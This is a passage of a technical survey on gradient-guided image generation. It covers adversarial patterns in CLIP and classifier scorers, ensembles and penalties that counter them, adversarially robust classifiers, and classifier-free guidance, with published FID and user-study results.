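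Augustin and colleagues also ran a user study on edits that change an object in a photograph to a different class. Participants agreed that the edited image showed meaningful features of the new class in 81.3% of cases, compared with 63.7% for an earlier method, and that it looked realistic in 76.0% of cases, compared with 40.4%. This is evidence that people can see the requested content, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the crops, because the two methods differ in many other ways.

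### Following several scorers at once

Two scorers trained on different images, or from different random starting weights, may not respond to the same faint patterns, but both should respond to a visible cat because they learned to recognise cats. Averaging their gradients therefore strengthens the parts the gradients share relative to the parts specific to each scorer.

The weighted-sum scorer shows how strong the effect is. Suppose three scorers each have weights of +m or −m, chosen independently. For a quarter of the pixel values, all three weights agree and the average weight is m in size. For the rest, two weights oppose one, and the average is m/3. If an attacker changes every value in the direction of the average weight, the average gain per value is

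¼ · m + ¾ · m/3 = m/2

times the size of the change. The invisible change to a 224 × 224 image that raised one scorer by 590 m would still raise the average of three by 295 m. Even 100 independent scorers would leave about 8% of the gain. An ensemble weakens adversarial patterns but doesn't remove them.

Real scorers are not independent either. CLIP models often share a design or training images, and the same adversarial image can mislead even classifiers that share neither. If the three scorers agreed on half of their weights and differed randomly on the rest, three quarters of the gain would remain.

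The most detailed test of combined scorers comes from Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*. They use diffusion models that generate an image in a single step, which makes it cheap to carry a gradient back to the starting noise ε. Three of their four scorers, HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward, learned from people's choices between images generated for the same caption. The fourth is CLIP. Their method raises

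λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + λ₃R₃ + λ₄R₄ + K(ε)

where the R are the four ratings, the λ are their weights, and K(ε) = (d − 1) · log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2 for noise with d values. K is largest when the noise has a length of √(d − 1), which is typical of random noise.

Eyring and colleagues compared CLIP alone with all four scorers on captions that assign colours, shapes and textures to objects. The last three columns show how well the images matched these captions, as measured by a separate question-answering network on 50 captions per column.

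| Images | CLIP score | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo without optimisation | 0.362 | 60.4 | 48.5 | 61.8 |
| Raising CLIP alone | 0.483 | 70.1 | 66.9 | 79.6 |
| Raising all four scorers | 0.437 | 82.1 | 77.4 | 82.8 |

Using CLIP alone produced a higher CLIP score than combining it with the other scorers, but a lower match on all three measures. Part of the gain in CLIP score therefore did not come from better images, and adding the other scorers reduced that part. On a larger set of captions, raising the CLIP score alone also lowered the predicted aesthetic rating from 5.647 to 5.475, while raising all four scores together increased it to 5.704.

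These results need some caution because the four scorers are less varied than they seem. The question-answering network and ImageReward both build on a model called BLIP, so they may share weaknesses, and PickScore and HPSv2 both build on the same type of CLIP model. ImageReward alone also did almost as well as all four scorers on the larger set, reaching 0.772 for colour compared with 0.783.

GenEval provides a more independent check by using an object detector to test whether the requested objects appear in the image. ReNO raised SD-Turbo's GenEval score from 0.49 to 0.62. In a user study, people preferred the optimised images to SD-Turbo's originals 77% of the time. Both tests show that the gains were partly real, but neither compares one scorer with several.

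Besides using the ensemble, Eyring and colleagues limited the size of each gradient. They stopped after 50 steps because going all the way to the highest score could produce adversarial images. They also think the scorers limit the method, since generators of very different sizes gave similar results.

Later work found weaknesses in these safeguards. K restricts the length of the noise but not its direction, and *MIRA* (2025) points out that even tiny changes to the starting noise can produce a very different image. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) examined DNO, another method that optimises noise by gradient and penalises improbable noise. As the number of steps grew, DNO reached higher scores by adding unnatural fine-grained patterns to textured regions.

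Other researchers combine scorers when they retrain the generator with reinforcement learning. This method uses no pixel gradient, but the generator can still learn to produce images that score high but look bad. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles found that combining scorers only partly solved the problem. Visible defects were the common failure across scorers, so the researchers trained a small additional scorer to penalise them, which made the images look more realistic.

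*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports more favourable results. A model trained on GenEval alone produced the right objects but simplified the composition and left out backgrounds. Adding a human-preference scorer during training kept the objects and brought back richer scenes. This may have worked because the two scorers measured quite different things.

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) lists ReNO among the methods that still suffer from spurious gains, and describes early stopping as a way to avoid the collapse without removing its cause. Its researchers generated 50 images for each of 20 captions and found that the highest reachable score varies by caption. A single target score would therefore push some images past the score a good picture can reach.

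### Penalties and growing pictures

Another approach is to make faint patterns costly or slow to build. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, optimised pixels directly, with no generator, to see what CLIP associates with a caption. They averaged over a batch of randomly rotated, resized, recoloured and noisy copies, and added two penalties:

α · TV(x) + β · ‖x‖₁

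Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and the last term adds up the absolute pixel values. TV is very effective against stripes. Over an area of 100 × 100 pixels, one-pixel stripes of strength δ have a TV of about 20,000 · δ, while a square of the same size brightened evenly by δ has only 400 · δ, all of it along the edges.

The picture also grew during the run, from 64 × 64 pixels to 128 × 128 at step 900 and 224 × 224 at step 1,800 of 3,400. A 64 × 64 colour picture has 12,288 values, compared with 150,528 at 224 × 224, so the optimiser has fewer ways to add a faint pattern while the layout forms.

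The resulting pictures were often recognisable, including imaginary scenes such as a panda mixing chemicals. Using CLIP models trained on 12 or 15 million image-caption pairs as scorers gave much poorer pictures than using one trained on 400 million.

### Building the image from layers

Fort and Whitaker call their method Direct Ascent Synthesis. It describes the picture as a sum of layers P_r, from a single 1 × 1 cell up to a grid of 224 × 224 cells:

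x = ½ + ½ · tanh(Σ resize(P_r))

The program enlarges each layer to full size before summing them, and the tanh function keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. The optimiser adjusts all the layers at once for 100 steps. At each step, the program makes 32 copies of the picture, shifts each by up to 56 pixels in each direction and adds noise. Three CLIP models with the same ViT-B/32 design but different training data then rate the copies.

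The layers help because they make large shapes grow much faster than faint patterns, as the chain rule shows. Suppose enlarging a layer copies each cell. In the 14 × 14 layer, one cell covers 16 × 16 = 256 pixels, and its gradient is the sum of their 256 gradients. If all of them equal g, a step of size η moves the cell, and every pixel under it, by 256 · η · g. The finest layer moves each pixel by only η · g. For one-pixel stripes, the 256 gradients cancel and the coarse layer doesn't move. This calculation applies to plain gradient descent, which Fort and Whitaker used. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each gradient, would change the proportions.

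The finest layer can produce every pattern by itself, so the layers don't rule out any picture. They only change which pictures the optimiser reaches first, which means the limited number of steps may matter too.

Fort and Whitaker's three-picture comparison adds the altered copies and the ensemble in one step, before adding the layers, so the pictures don't show what each contributes. Fort and Whitaker say that the layers and the altered copies each fail alone, that the ensemble improved quality only marginally and that one CLIP model is enough. The small gain fits the arithmetic for three scorers, particularly since all three have the same design. Some other CLIP models gave very poor pictures for no obvious reason.

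The evidence consists almost entirely of pictures. Fort and Whitaker report one measurement, which shows that the balance of coarse and fine detail in a generated image is close to that of natural photographs. This means the image isn't mainly fine noise, but it doesn't show that the image matches its caption. They also acknowledge that quality varies between runs and captions, and that no complete theory explains why the layers work.

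Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, used the layered method to study how Gemma 3 4B, a language model that also accepts images, represents concepts internally. For a word such as "Jupiter", they took the model's internal activity at a chosen processing stage and optimised a picture until it produced similar activity at the same stage. They did this for more than 100 concepts at seven stages, then asked a different model, GPT-5, what each picture showed.

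At the first stage, when the question named the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, about 70% of the seasons and about half of the activities. Without that hint, it reliably recognised only animals. It recognised almost none of the famous people or nationalities, and at the middle stages of Gemma, recognition dropped sharply in nearly every category.

Some of the pictures contained the concept written out as text. Wybitul and colleagues also caution that people would not easily recognise many of the pictures GPT-5 recognised. A second network's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem, even when that network took no part in the optimisation. Wybitul and colleagues also suspect that the restrictions may sometimes be too strong and keep the method from finding a match that exists.

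### Cost, composition and errors that remain

Every altered copy needs its own forward and backward pass through the scorer. On a V100, VQGAN-CLIP took 188 seconds per image, compared with 9.7 seconds for the public version of GLIDE. FuseDream took about three minutes on a GTX 3090, more than half of it spent choosing the starting codes. On SD-Turbo, ReNO took 10 seconds with CLIP alone and 20 seconds with four scorers, and memory use rose from 10 to 15 gigabytes. Its speed advantage comes mainly from the one-step generator.

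The tricks can also change the composition. When the program mirrors half of the copies, a picture and its mirror image get the same average score, even for a caption like "a dog to the left of a cat". Cropping raises the score of pictures in which each part matches the caption by itself, which may lead to repeated objects. Fort and Whitaker added the caption "multiple exposure" with a negative weight to keep several pictures from overlapping in one image, and "cohesive single subject" with a positive weight when they generated flags. Wybitul and colleagues gave the centre of the picture more weight for a similar reason.

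Some errors come from how the scorer represents the caption. For "A big dog chasing a small kitten", Kazemi and colleagues got a big kitten chasing a small dog. They attribute this to CLIP treating a caption more like a collection of words than a sentence. The caption "A beautiful landscape" repeatedly produced pictures that a safety filter flagged as sexual content. Averaging over altered copies doesn't help here, because the unwanted content is visible in every copy.

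Augustin and colleagues found similar errors in realistic images. They searched for pictures that CLIP assigned to a class with high confidence but that ConvNeXt, a classifier trained on ImageNet, did not. CLIP labelled a spoon on a wooden table as a "wooden spoon" and a stone bridge as a "steel arch bridge". It made the same errors on real photographs, labelling 14% of ImageNet's test photographs of viaducts as steel arch bridges. ConvNeXt's low confidence in the generated pictures suggests that a scorer with different training can catch errors that remain after averaging over copies.

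## Classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes

Adversarial training changes the scorer itself, unlike altered copies, ensembles and penalties. For each training image, the program searches for the small change that most misleads the classifier, then trains the classifier to label the changed image correctly.

### Training on the worst small change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the method into one formula. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L small on average. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after the worst permitted change δ to each image x with label y:

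minimise over θ: average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a deep network, so they approximate it with a search called projected gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255, it works like this:

1. The program changes every pixel value by a random amount of at most ε = 8.
2. Back-propagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and the program moves every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
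3. If a value is now more than 8 away from the original, the program moves it back to that limit.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has taken seven steps.
5. The optimiser updates the network's weights to lower the loss on the changed image, using the original label.

Step 2 applies the fast gradient sign method in small increments. It resembles a guidance step, but it moves the image away from its label instead of toward a wanted one.

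To test whether the search could miss the worst change, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different changes but at almost the same loss, so a single run is probably about as good as any other gradient-based search. Networks trained against a search that took one large step learned to handle that attack but had no resistance to the multi-step one.

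The weighted-sum scorer shows how adversarial training affects a gradient. Suppose it rates cats positive and dogs negative, and a certain pixel is on average 1/255 brighter than the midpoint in photographs of cats and 1/255 darker in photographs of dogs. A weight of w on this pixel moves the average rating w/255 in the right direction. The difference is too small to see, but 150,528 such pixels could add up to an accurate classifier. An attacker who may change each value by 8/255 can shift the rating 8w/255 the wrong way, eight times what the weight contributes, so adversarial training pushes the weight toward zero. Weights remain useful only on pixels where the class averages are further from the midpoint than the permitted change. Since the weights are the gradient, a guidance step would then change mainly those pixels.

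### Gradients that people can recognise

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel of an image. In adversarially trained networks, the gradient followed features that people notice, such as edges, much more closely than in ordinary networks. Researchers now call this property perceptually aligned gradients. It is a side effect of training, since the training objective doesn't include human perception.

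Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues used this property to make pictures in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019). Without a separate generator, they changed an image's pixels to raise the score that an adversarially robust classifier gave to a class. With one such classifier per data set, they generated images, filled in missing parts, translated images from one kind to another and sharpened low-resolution pictures. *MAGIC* (2022) credits them as the first to use a robust classifier for synthesis. In Shen and colleagues' bird pictures, the robust classifier likewise gave the most vivid results.

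Researchers disagree about the cause. *MAGIC* cites two explanations. One is that adversarial training makes a classifier learn higher-level features, from which an optimiser can recover an image. The other is that this training keeps the classifier's gradient close to the directions in which natural images vary.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) proposes that a classifier has such gradients when it ignores changes that lead away from natural images but still responds to differences between natural images. The study tested this by comparing classifiers' gradients with separate estimates of the score function, the direction toward more probable images. On CIFAR-10, for three ways of making a classifier robust, the similarity between the two rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell. On 64 × 64 ImageNet images, excessively robust models lost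 both accuracy and alignment, presumably because too much robustness makes a classifier ignore real differences between classes.

The connection also works in the other direction. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers directly to have perceptually aligned gradients. This made the classifiers significantly harder to attack, and better alignment brought more robustness.

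Both studies, however, used a formula in place of human perception. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the field, cautions that claims about robust models' alignment with people are based mostly on visualisations.

### A classifier that is both noise-aware and robust

An adversarially robust classifier trained on clean images still performs poorly on a diffusion model's noisy ones. Kawar and colleagues therefore used adversarial training on noisy images, with Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier architecture and ImageNet images of 128 × 128 pixels. For each image, they pick a random diffusion step, add the noise for that step, and run up to seven steps of projected gradient descent on the noisy image. The total change has an L2 norm of at most 0.5, or about 0.002 per color value if spread evenly. The attack stops as soon as the classifier gets the image wrong, because a full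 attack on a very noisy image could be too hard for a classifier early in training.

They also argue that this training removes the freedom that ordinary training leaves in a classifier's gradient, because the attack uses the gradient, so any change to it would affect the loss. This argument fails for Srinivas and Fleuret's exact result, because adding the same function to every logit changes neither the loss nor the attack. Adversarial training does penalise a loss that rises steeply across the whole permitted change, but a fine ripple of tiny height in the loss could also escape this penalty, because it can't raise the loss by more than its height. Because of these two exceptions, the case for robust classifiers depends on experiments.

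In the main comparison, Kawar and colleagues used each classifier to guide Dhariwal and Nichol's class-conditional diffusion model at the guidance scale that worked best for that classifier, and computed the measures from 50,000 images.

| Guidance | Scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary noise-aware classifier | 0.5 | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
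| Robust noise-aware classifier | 1 | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Most of the improvement in FID comes from guidance itself, and adversarial training adds only 0.12. The gain may be small because the ordinary classifier was already trained on noisy images, which makes gradients somewhat easier for people to interpret. The robust classifier's recall is lower because it ran at a higher guidance scale. When both classifiers ran at scale 1, the robust one had better precision (0.82 against 0.80) and recall (0.56 against 0.53), and it was also better on both measures at scales 2 and 4.

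Kawar and colleagues point out that a best scale of 1 agrees with theory. In their smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, both classifiers worked best at 0.125, which doesn't support this reading. The table gives the FID at each scale, computed from 10,000 images.

| Classifier | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise-aware | 7.67 | 7.65 | 7.62 | 7.65 | 7.87 |
| Robust noise-aware | 7.67 | 7.62 | 7.58 | 7.60 | 7.79 |

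The robust classifier is ahead at every scale above zero, so tuning the scale doesn't close the gap. But the gap is small. The unguided diffusion model's FID changed by more, from 7.67 to 7.91, when it was trained for another 100,000 iterations. Kawar and colleagues also tried 15 combinations of attack size and number of steps, and the FIDs ranged only from 7.60 to 7.67.

The human test is more informative. Kawar and colleagues drew 200 class labels at random and generated two images for each from the same random start, one with each classifier. Participants saw each pair in random order with its label and answered the question "Which image is more realistic, and more aligned to the description?" with left, right or same. Each pair received between 19 and 36 answers, 5,018 in all. Of these, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier, 32.4% favoured the ordinary one and 27.2% were "same". Among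 participants who chose a side, a majority preferred the robust classifier's image in 61.5% of pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5%. Where the ordinary classifier's images were better, they mostly had better lighting, colour saturation or focus.

This shows a moderate preference, but the guidance scales differed here too, so stronger guidance could explain part of it. The question also combines realism and content. More importantly, the diffusion model received the class label at every step and could produce the class without guidance. The study therefore doesn't show whether a robust classifier can add content that the generator would otherwise leave out.

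### Optimising images against robust CLIP

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, removed the generator altogether. They started from public CLIP models and continued training the image encoders on ImageNet for two epochs (passes through the data), with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value. One of their two methods, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match the changed image with its class name. The other, FARE, uses no labels and minimises

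max over δ of ‖f₀(x) − f(x + δ)‖²

where f₀ is the original encoder and f the new one. The changed image must keep nearly the same embedding that the original CLIP gave the unchanged one, so the new encoder still works with CLIP's text encoder for any caption.

They then optimised an image's pixels to raise its similarity to a caption. They started from a grey image with faint noise and took 500 steps, without using altered copies of the image. Ordinary CLIP produced mainly noise, while the robust versions produced recognisable features of the caption, including famous paintings and public figures.

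In a second run, they averaged over 32 copies with random shifts, colour changes and missing patches. Ordinary CLIP now gave recognisable pictures as well, but the robust models' pictures were clearly better and had much less fine-grained noise. So averaging over altered copies makes up for part of what ordinary CLIP lacks, but robust training still helps. The evidence for both runs consists of example pictures.

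In a related experiment, Croce and colleagues took 100 photographs and, for each, optimised a new image until its embedding matched the photograph's. They did this with several encoders, including DINO, which learns without captions, and the FARE version of robust CLIP. They then used each encoder to score how similar the reconstructions were to the original photographs.

| Encoder that guided the reconstruction | Rated by ordinary CLIP | Rated by robust CLIP | Rated by ordinary DINO | Rated by robust DINO |
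|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Robust CLIP | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary DINO | 0.26 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Robust DINO | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Reconstructions made with ordinary CLIP looked like noise, but ordinary CLIP rated them nearly perfect. In those made with robust CLIP, people could recognise the subject, the colours and sometimes even small text, yet ordinary CLIP rated them only 0.70. Ordinary DINO, which was not used to optimise either set, rated the ordinary CLIP reconstructions 0.07 and the robust CLIP ones 0.43. A robust encoder's reconstructions therefore transfer to other scorers much better than an ordinary encoder's.

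In one test, the robust models also agreed more often with people about which of two images was more similar to a third. CLIP with a ConvNeXt-B encoder made the same choice as people 87.2% of the time, and its robust versions did so 90.6% (FARE) and 92.3% (TeCoA) of the time. Croce and colleagues leave the use of robust CLIP to guide generators for future work.

### Correcting a flow model

A newer use involves no labels or captions. A flow model, a close relative of the diffusion model, turns noise into an image by following a learned velocity at each moment. It adds no more noise along the way, so a program can also run it backwards, from a real photograph toward noise. If the reversal were exact, running the model forward from any point on this path would lead back to the photograph.

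In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to tell these backward paths from the model's ordinary forward ones at each time step. During generation, the classifier's gradient moves the unfinished image toward the backward paths. To make this gradient useful, they train the classifier adversarially. They also add a little noise to points on the backward paths and train the gradient to point back toward the original points.

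On CIFAR-10, they measured the cost of sampling in network evaluations, with each classifier correction counting as two.

| Sampling method | Network evaluations | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Flow model alone | 40 | 4.34 |
| Flow model alone | 52 | 3.59 |
| Flow model alone | 60 | 3.47 |
| One classifier correction | 42 | 3.57 |
| Five classifier corrections | 50 | 3.47 |
| One correction by a score model | 41 | 3.45 |

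One correction lowered the FID from 4.34 to 3.57. The flow model alone got about the same result with ten more evaluations, so the correction mainly improves speed. A score model, which estimates the score function of the backward paths directly, did slightly better overall and needs no adversarial training. Bojan and colleagues used only the score model in their larger experiment on ImageNet. The classifier was also more sensitive to the choice of flow model, and its best FID with a second flow model was 3.62.

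When they left out the adversarial training, the gradients became unstable and additional correction steps no longer improved the images consistently. This is the clearest evidence here that adversarial training matters for a sampler, although the classifier separates generated images from real ones instead of recognising content. They also gave the classifier class labels and steered images toward chosen classes, but they report only sample pictures for this test.

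### What robustness costs

Robust classifiers are less accurate on ordinary images. Mądry and colleagues' network for CIFAR-10 classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. For CLIP with the ConvNeXt-B encoder, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.8% to 67.1% with TeCoA and 62.6% with FARE. Average accuracy on 13 other data sets fell from 71.6% to 56.2% with TeCoA and 60.2% with FARE, so FARE would be the better choice for captions about things outside ImageNet. Guidance from a less accurate classifier could produce a recognisable picture of a similar but wrong class. *MAGIC* limits the drop in accuracy by training with small perturbations only, which gives a weakly robust classifier that stays accurate.

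Adversarial training also takes more computation than ordinary training. Seven attack steps and one weight update need about eight forward and backward passes per image instead of one. Kawar and colleagues saved some of this computation with early stopping, and Croce and colleagues avoided most of it by starting from CLIP models that were already trained. The network must also be large enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against the multi-step attack, the networks predicted the same class for every image.

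Even within the limit used in training, the protection is partial. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step attack. The FARE version of ConvNeXt-B classified 42.3% of ImageNet images correctly under attacks of 2/255 and 23.4% under attacks of 4/255, the size used in its training. Ordinary CLIP classified none correctly at either size. Robustness can disappear quickly beyond the training limit, as it did for Mądry and colleagues' handwritten-digit network.

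Image optimisation changes images by far more than these limits. A change of 4/255 to every value of a 224 × 224 image has a length of about 6, while Croce and colleagues let their optimiser move up to 100 from the grey starting image. Kawar and colleagues trained with changes of at most 0.5 and then, as a demonstration, used their classifier to alter photographs by up to 100. In both cases the pictures showed the requested class or caption much better than pictures made with an ordinary scorer, but adversarial training gives no guarantees for changes this large.

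## Classifier-free guidance and the question of gamed metrics

The remedies described so far keep a separate scorer and make its gradient more useful. Classifier-free guidance has no separate scorer and steers a diffusion model by the difference between the model's own predictions with and without the label or caption. Ho and Salimans introduced the method in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022; short workshop version 2021), partly because they suspected that classifier guidance might be gaming the usual measures of image quality.

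### The suspicion and the practical motives

Classifier guidance follows a classifier's gradient, as an adversarial attack does. FID and the Inception Score also depend on a classifier, Inception, so Ho and Salimans asked whether classifier guidance improves these scores simply because it is adversarial against such classifiers. They had a similar worry about GANs, which already did well on both scores and whose generators also learn by following the gradient of a classifier, the discriminator.

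The Inception Score and FID are both easy to fool with a direct attack. The Inception Score can't exceed 1,000 when the classifier has 1,000 classes, and *A Note on the Inception Score* (2018) reports images made with Inception's own gradient that reached 900 and 986. *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (2022) describes an attack on FID that used 100 gradient steps to give each random starting image nearly the same Inception features as a real photograph. The images still looked like noise, but their FID against ImageNet was 1.05, lower than any FID that Ho and Salimans report for a generator. FID's features are also closely tied to the ImageNet classes, since a single affine step (a matrix multiplication and a shift) turns them into class logits (*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, 2022).

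These attacks followed the gradient of Inception. Classifier guidance follows the gradient of a different network, so its faint patterns would improve FID only if Inception responded to them too. Adversarial patterns often transfer between classifiers, so the suspicion is reasonable, but Ho and Salimans offered no direct evidence for it.

They also had practical reasons. Their method needs no extra classifier trained on noisy images, and they call its simplicity its most practical advantage, since it changes one line of code in training and one in sampling. They wanted to know whether a diffusion model alone could trade variety for quality, as a GAN can when its random inputs come from a narrower range.

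Nichol and colleagues gave two reasons for using classifier-free guidance in GLIDE, neither related to adversarial images. The method can draw on what the diffusion model has learned instead of depending on a separate and sometimes smaller classifier. It also simplifies guidance by captions, which are hard for a classifier to predict.

### Training with and without the label

The only change to training is that the program replaces each image's label with an empty placeholder at a fixed probability, such as 10%. One network thus learns two predictions, ε̂(xₜ, c) for images with label c and ε̂(xₜ) for images without a label. Nichol and colleagues first trained GLIDE on captions, then continued training with 20% of the captions replaced by empty text.

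Ho and Salimans trained on 64 × 64 ImageNet images with the label dropped 10%, 20% or 50% of the time. Dropping it 10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well, with best FIDs of 1.55 and 1.62, and 50% was worse at 1.91. The network therefore needs only a small part of its training to learn to predict without a label.

To generate an image, the sampler runs the network twice at each step and combines the results:

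ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε̂(xₜ, c) − w · ε̂(xₜ)

This is the same as the prediction with the label plus w times the difference between the two predictions. If the network predicts noise of 0.5 for a pixel with the label and 0.3 without it, the difference is 0.2, and w = 3 gives a guided prediction of 0.5 + 3 · 0.2 = 1.1.

The formula comes from classifier guidance by way of Bayes' rule, which expresses the probability of a label through the densities of images with and without it:

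p(c | xₜ) = p(c) · p(xₜ | c) / p(xₜ)

Taking the logarithm and then the gradient with respect to the image removes p(c), which doesn't depend on the image:

∇ log p(c | xₜ) = ∇ log p(xₜ | c) − ∇ log p(xₜ)

Both terms on the right are score functions, which a diffusion model estimates through its noise predictions. Substituting them gives

∇ log p(c | xₜ) ≈ −(ε̂(xₜ, c) − ε̂(xₜ)) / √(1 − ᾱₜ)

When a model already receives the label, classifier guidance subtracts w · √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ∇ log p(c | xₜ) from the model's noise prediction. Substituting the last line into this expression gives the classifier-free formula. Ho and Salimans call p(c | xₜ) an implicit classifier because it is derived from the diffusion model, without a network that outputs label probabilities.

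The derivation doesn't guarantee that the implicit classifier is a good guide. Ho and Salimans cite earlier work in which classifiers derived from generative models did worse than classifiers trained directly, even when the generative model had exactly the right form. They therefore relied on experiments.

### Two ways to write the scale

Nichol and colleagues write the same method with a different scale:

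ε̃ = ε̂(xₜ) + s · (ε̂(xₜ, c) − ε̂(xₜ))

Comparing the two formulas gives s = 1 + w. No guidance means w = 0 (s = 1), and ignoring the label means w = −1 (s = 0).

Later papers use both conventions, sometimes with the same letter. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (Backour, Lukoianov et al., 2026) writes w for what GLIDE calls s, and gives 7.5 as the published scale of Stable Diffusion 1.5. *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules* (Pokle, Doucet et al., 2026) also calls 7.5 typical for text-to-image models, but it uses Ho and Salimans's formula, in which 7.5 means s = 8.5. Both cite the original Stable Diffusion paper, so the 7.5 in the second paper is probably a value of s that wasn't converted.

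Classifier guidance scales need similar care. In theory, guiding an unconditional model with weight w + 1 is equivalent to guiding a conditional model with weight w. But Dhariwal and Nichol got their best results with a conditional model, so the equivalence doesn't hold closely in practice.

### Results on ImageNet

Ho and Salimans tested the method at 128 × 128 pixels with the architecture and settings that Dhariwal and Nichol had tuned for classifier guidance. The table gives some of their results with 256 sampling steps, computed from 50,000 images per row.

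| w | s | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7.27 | 82.45 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.53 | 106.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.43 | 158.47 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.98 | 207.98 |
| 1 | 2 | 7.86 | 297.98 |
| 4 | 5 | 21.53 | 421.03 |

The best FID, 2.43, was better than the 2.97 of Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier-guided model. Beyond w = 0.3, the Inception Score kept improving while FID worsened. At w = 1 the Inception Score was more than three times its unguided value, but FID was slightly worse than without guidance. At w = 4 FID was about three times as bad as without guidance. The strongly guided images were less varied, and those at w = 3 had noticeably saturated colours.

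Classifier-free guidance runs the diffusion model twice per step, so 256 steps take about twice as much computation as with a small classifier. Ho and Salimans regard their 128-step results as the fair comparison in speed. Their best FID at 128 steps was 3.02, slightly worse than the 2.97 for classifier guidance.

The gain from guidance also depends on the model and data. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that guidance at s = 1.5 improved the FID of DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model for ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, from 9.62 to 2.27. In *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, Zhao and Schwing (2025) found that FID on CIFAR-10 worsened steadily with more guidance, from 1.85 without it to 16.34 at s = 4. They attribute this to CIFAR-10's classes overlapping little, which leaves few ambiguous images for guidance to improve.

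### What the results establish

Ho and Salimans conclude that a purely generative model can improve FID and the Inception Score with a sampler that doesn't follow a classifier's gradient, and their experiments support this. The experiments don't show that the earlier gains from classifier guidance came only from better images. Classifier guidance could improve images in the same way as classifier-free guidance and also add faint patterns that Inception responds to. Part of its FID gain would then be false, and measuring another method's FID wouldn't reveal how much. Still, similar results from the two methods make a large false gain less likely, because no such gain is needed to explain the numbers.

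The Inception Score is especially weak evidence of quality here, because it rewards images whose class is easy to tell, and both kinds of guidance favour such images. A generator could raise its score by producing only the most typical members of each class, even if its images contained no adversarial patterns.

If the conditional and unconditional noise predictions were exact, their difference would be the exact gradient of the implicit classifier, so classifier-free guidance would also follow a classifier's gradient. *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (2024) states that classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance would then produce processes with the same distribution. If following a classifier's gradient were enough to make a method adversarial, both would be adversarial.

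Adversarial images exploit a classifier's errors, and an exact classifier has none. The useful comparison is therefore between the errors of an ordinary classifier and those of the implicit classifier in classifier-free guidance. Ordinary training puts little constraint on a classifier's gradient, as the experiments of Srinivas and Fleuret and of Sahu and colleagues illustrated. Training a diffusion model to predict noise constrains the score function at every pixel, and guidance uses that function directly. This is a stronger reason to trust classifier-free guidance than the absence of a separate classifier. However, it applies only to noisy images like those in training, and a large guidance scale can push the sampler away from them.

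### Whether the guidance term is a gradient

Ho and Salimans argue that their sampler can't count as a gradient-based attack on a classifier, because the difference between two outputs of a real diffusion network is in general not the gradient of any classifier. Each output is a list of numbers, and nothing in the network's design forces that list to be the gradient of some function.

Later measurements support the premise. If a vector field is the gradient of some function, its integral along any closed path must be zero, because the function has the same value at the start and end. *Are We Really Learning the Score Function?* (Vuong, McCann and colleagues, 2025) tested a small diffusion model of handwritten digits along three kinds of closed path and found that the integrals were not zero. The model also failed a second test, on the derivatives of its output, and results on CIFAR-10 were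 similar. *Diffusion Models for Sampling Near Criticality in Lattice Field Theories* (2026) found a small but clear non-gradient part in a physics application.

The models nevertheless generated good samples, and the explanation weakens Ho and Salimans's reply. *On gauge freedom, conservativity and intrinsic dimensionality estimation in diffusion models* (2024) shows that being a gradient is neither necessary nor sufficient for exact sampling. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Diffusion Models Observe Only Gradients*, split a model's error into a gradient part and a circulating part. The circulating part moves images around without changing their overall distribution, much as stirring evenly mixed water leaves it evenly mixed. In experiments on small pictures of clothing, the gradient part of the error correlated with FID at 0.96 to 0.97, compared with 0.76 to 0.94 for the whole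 error.

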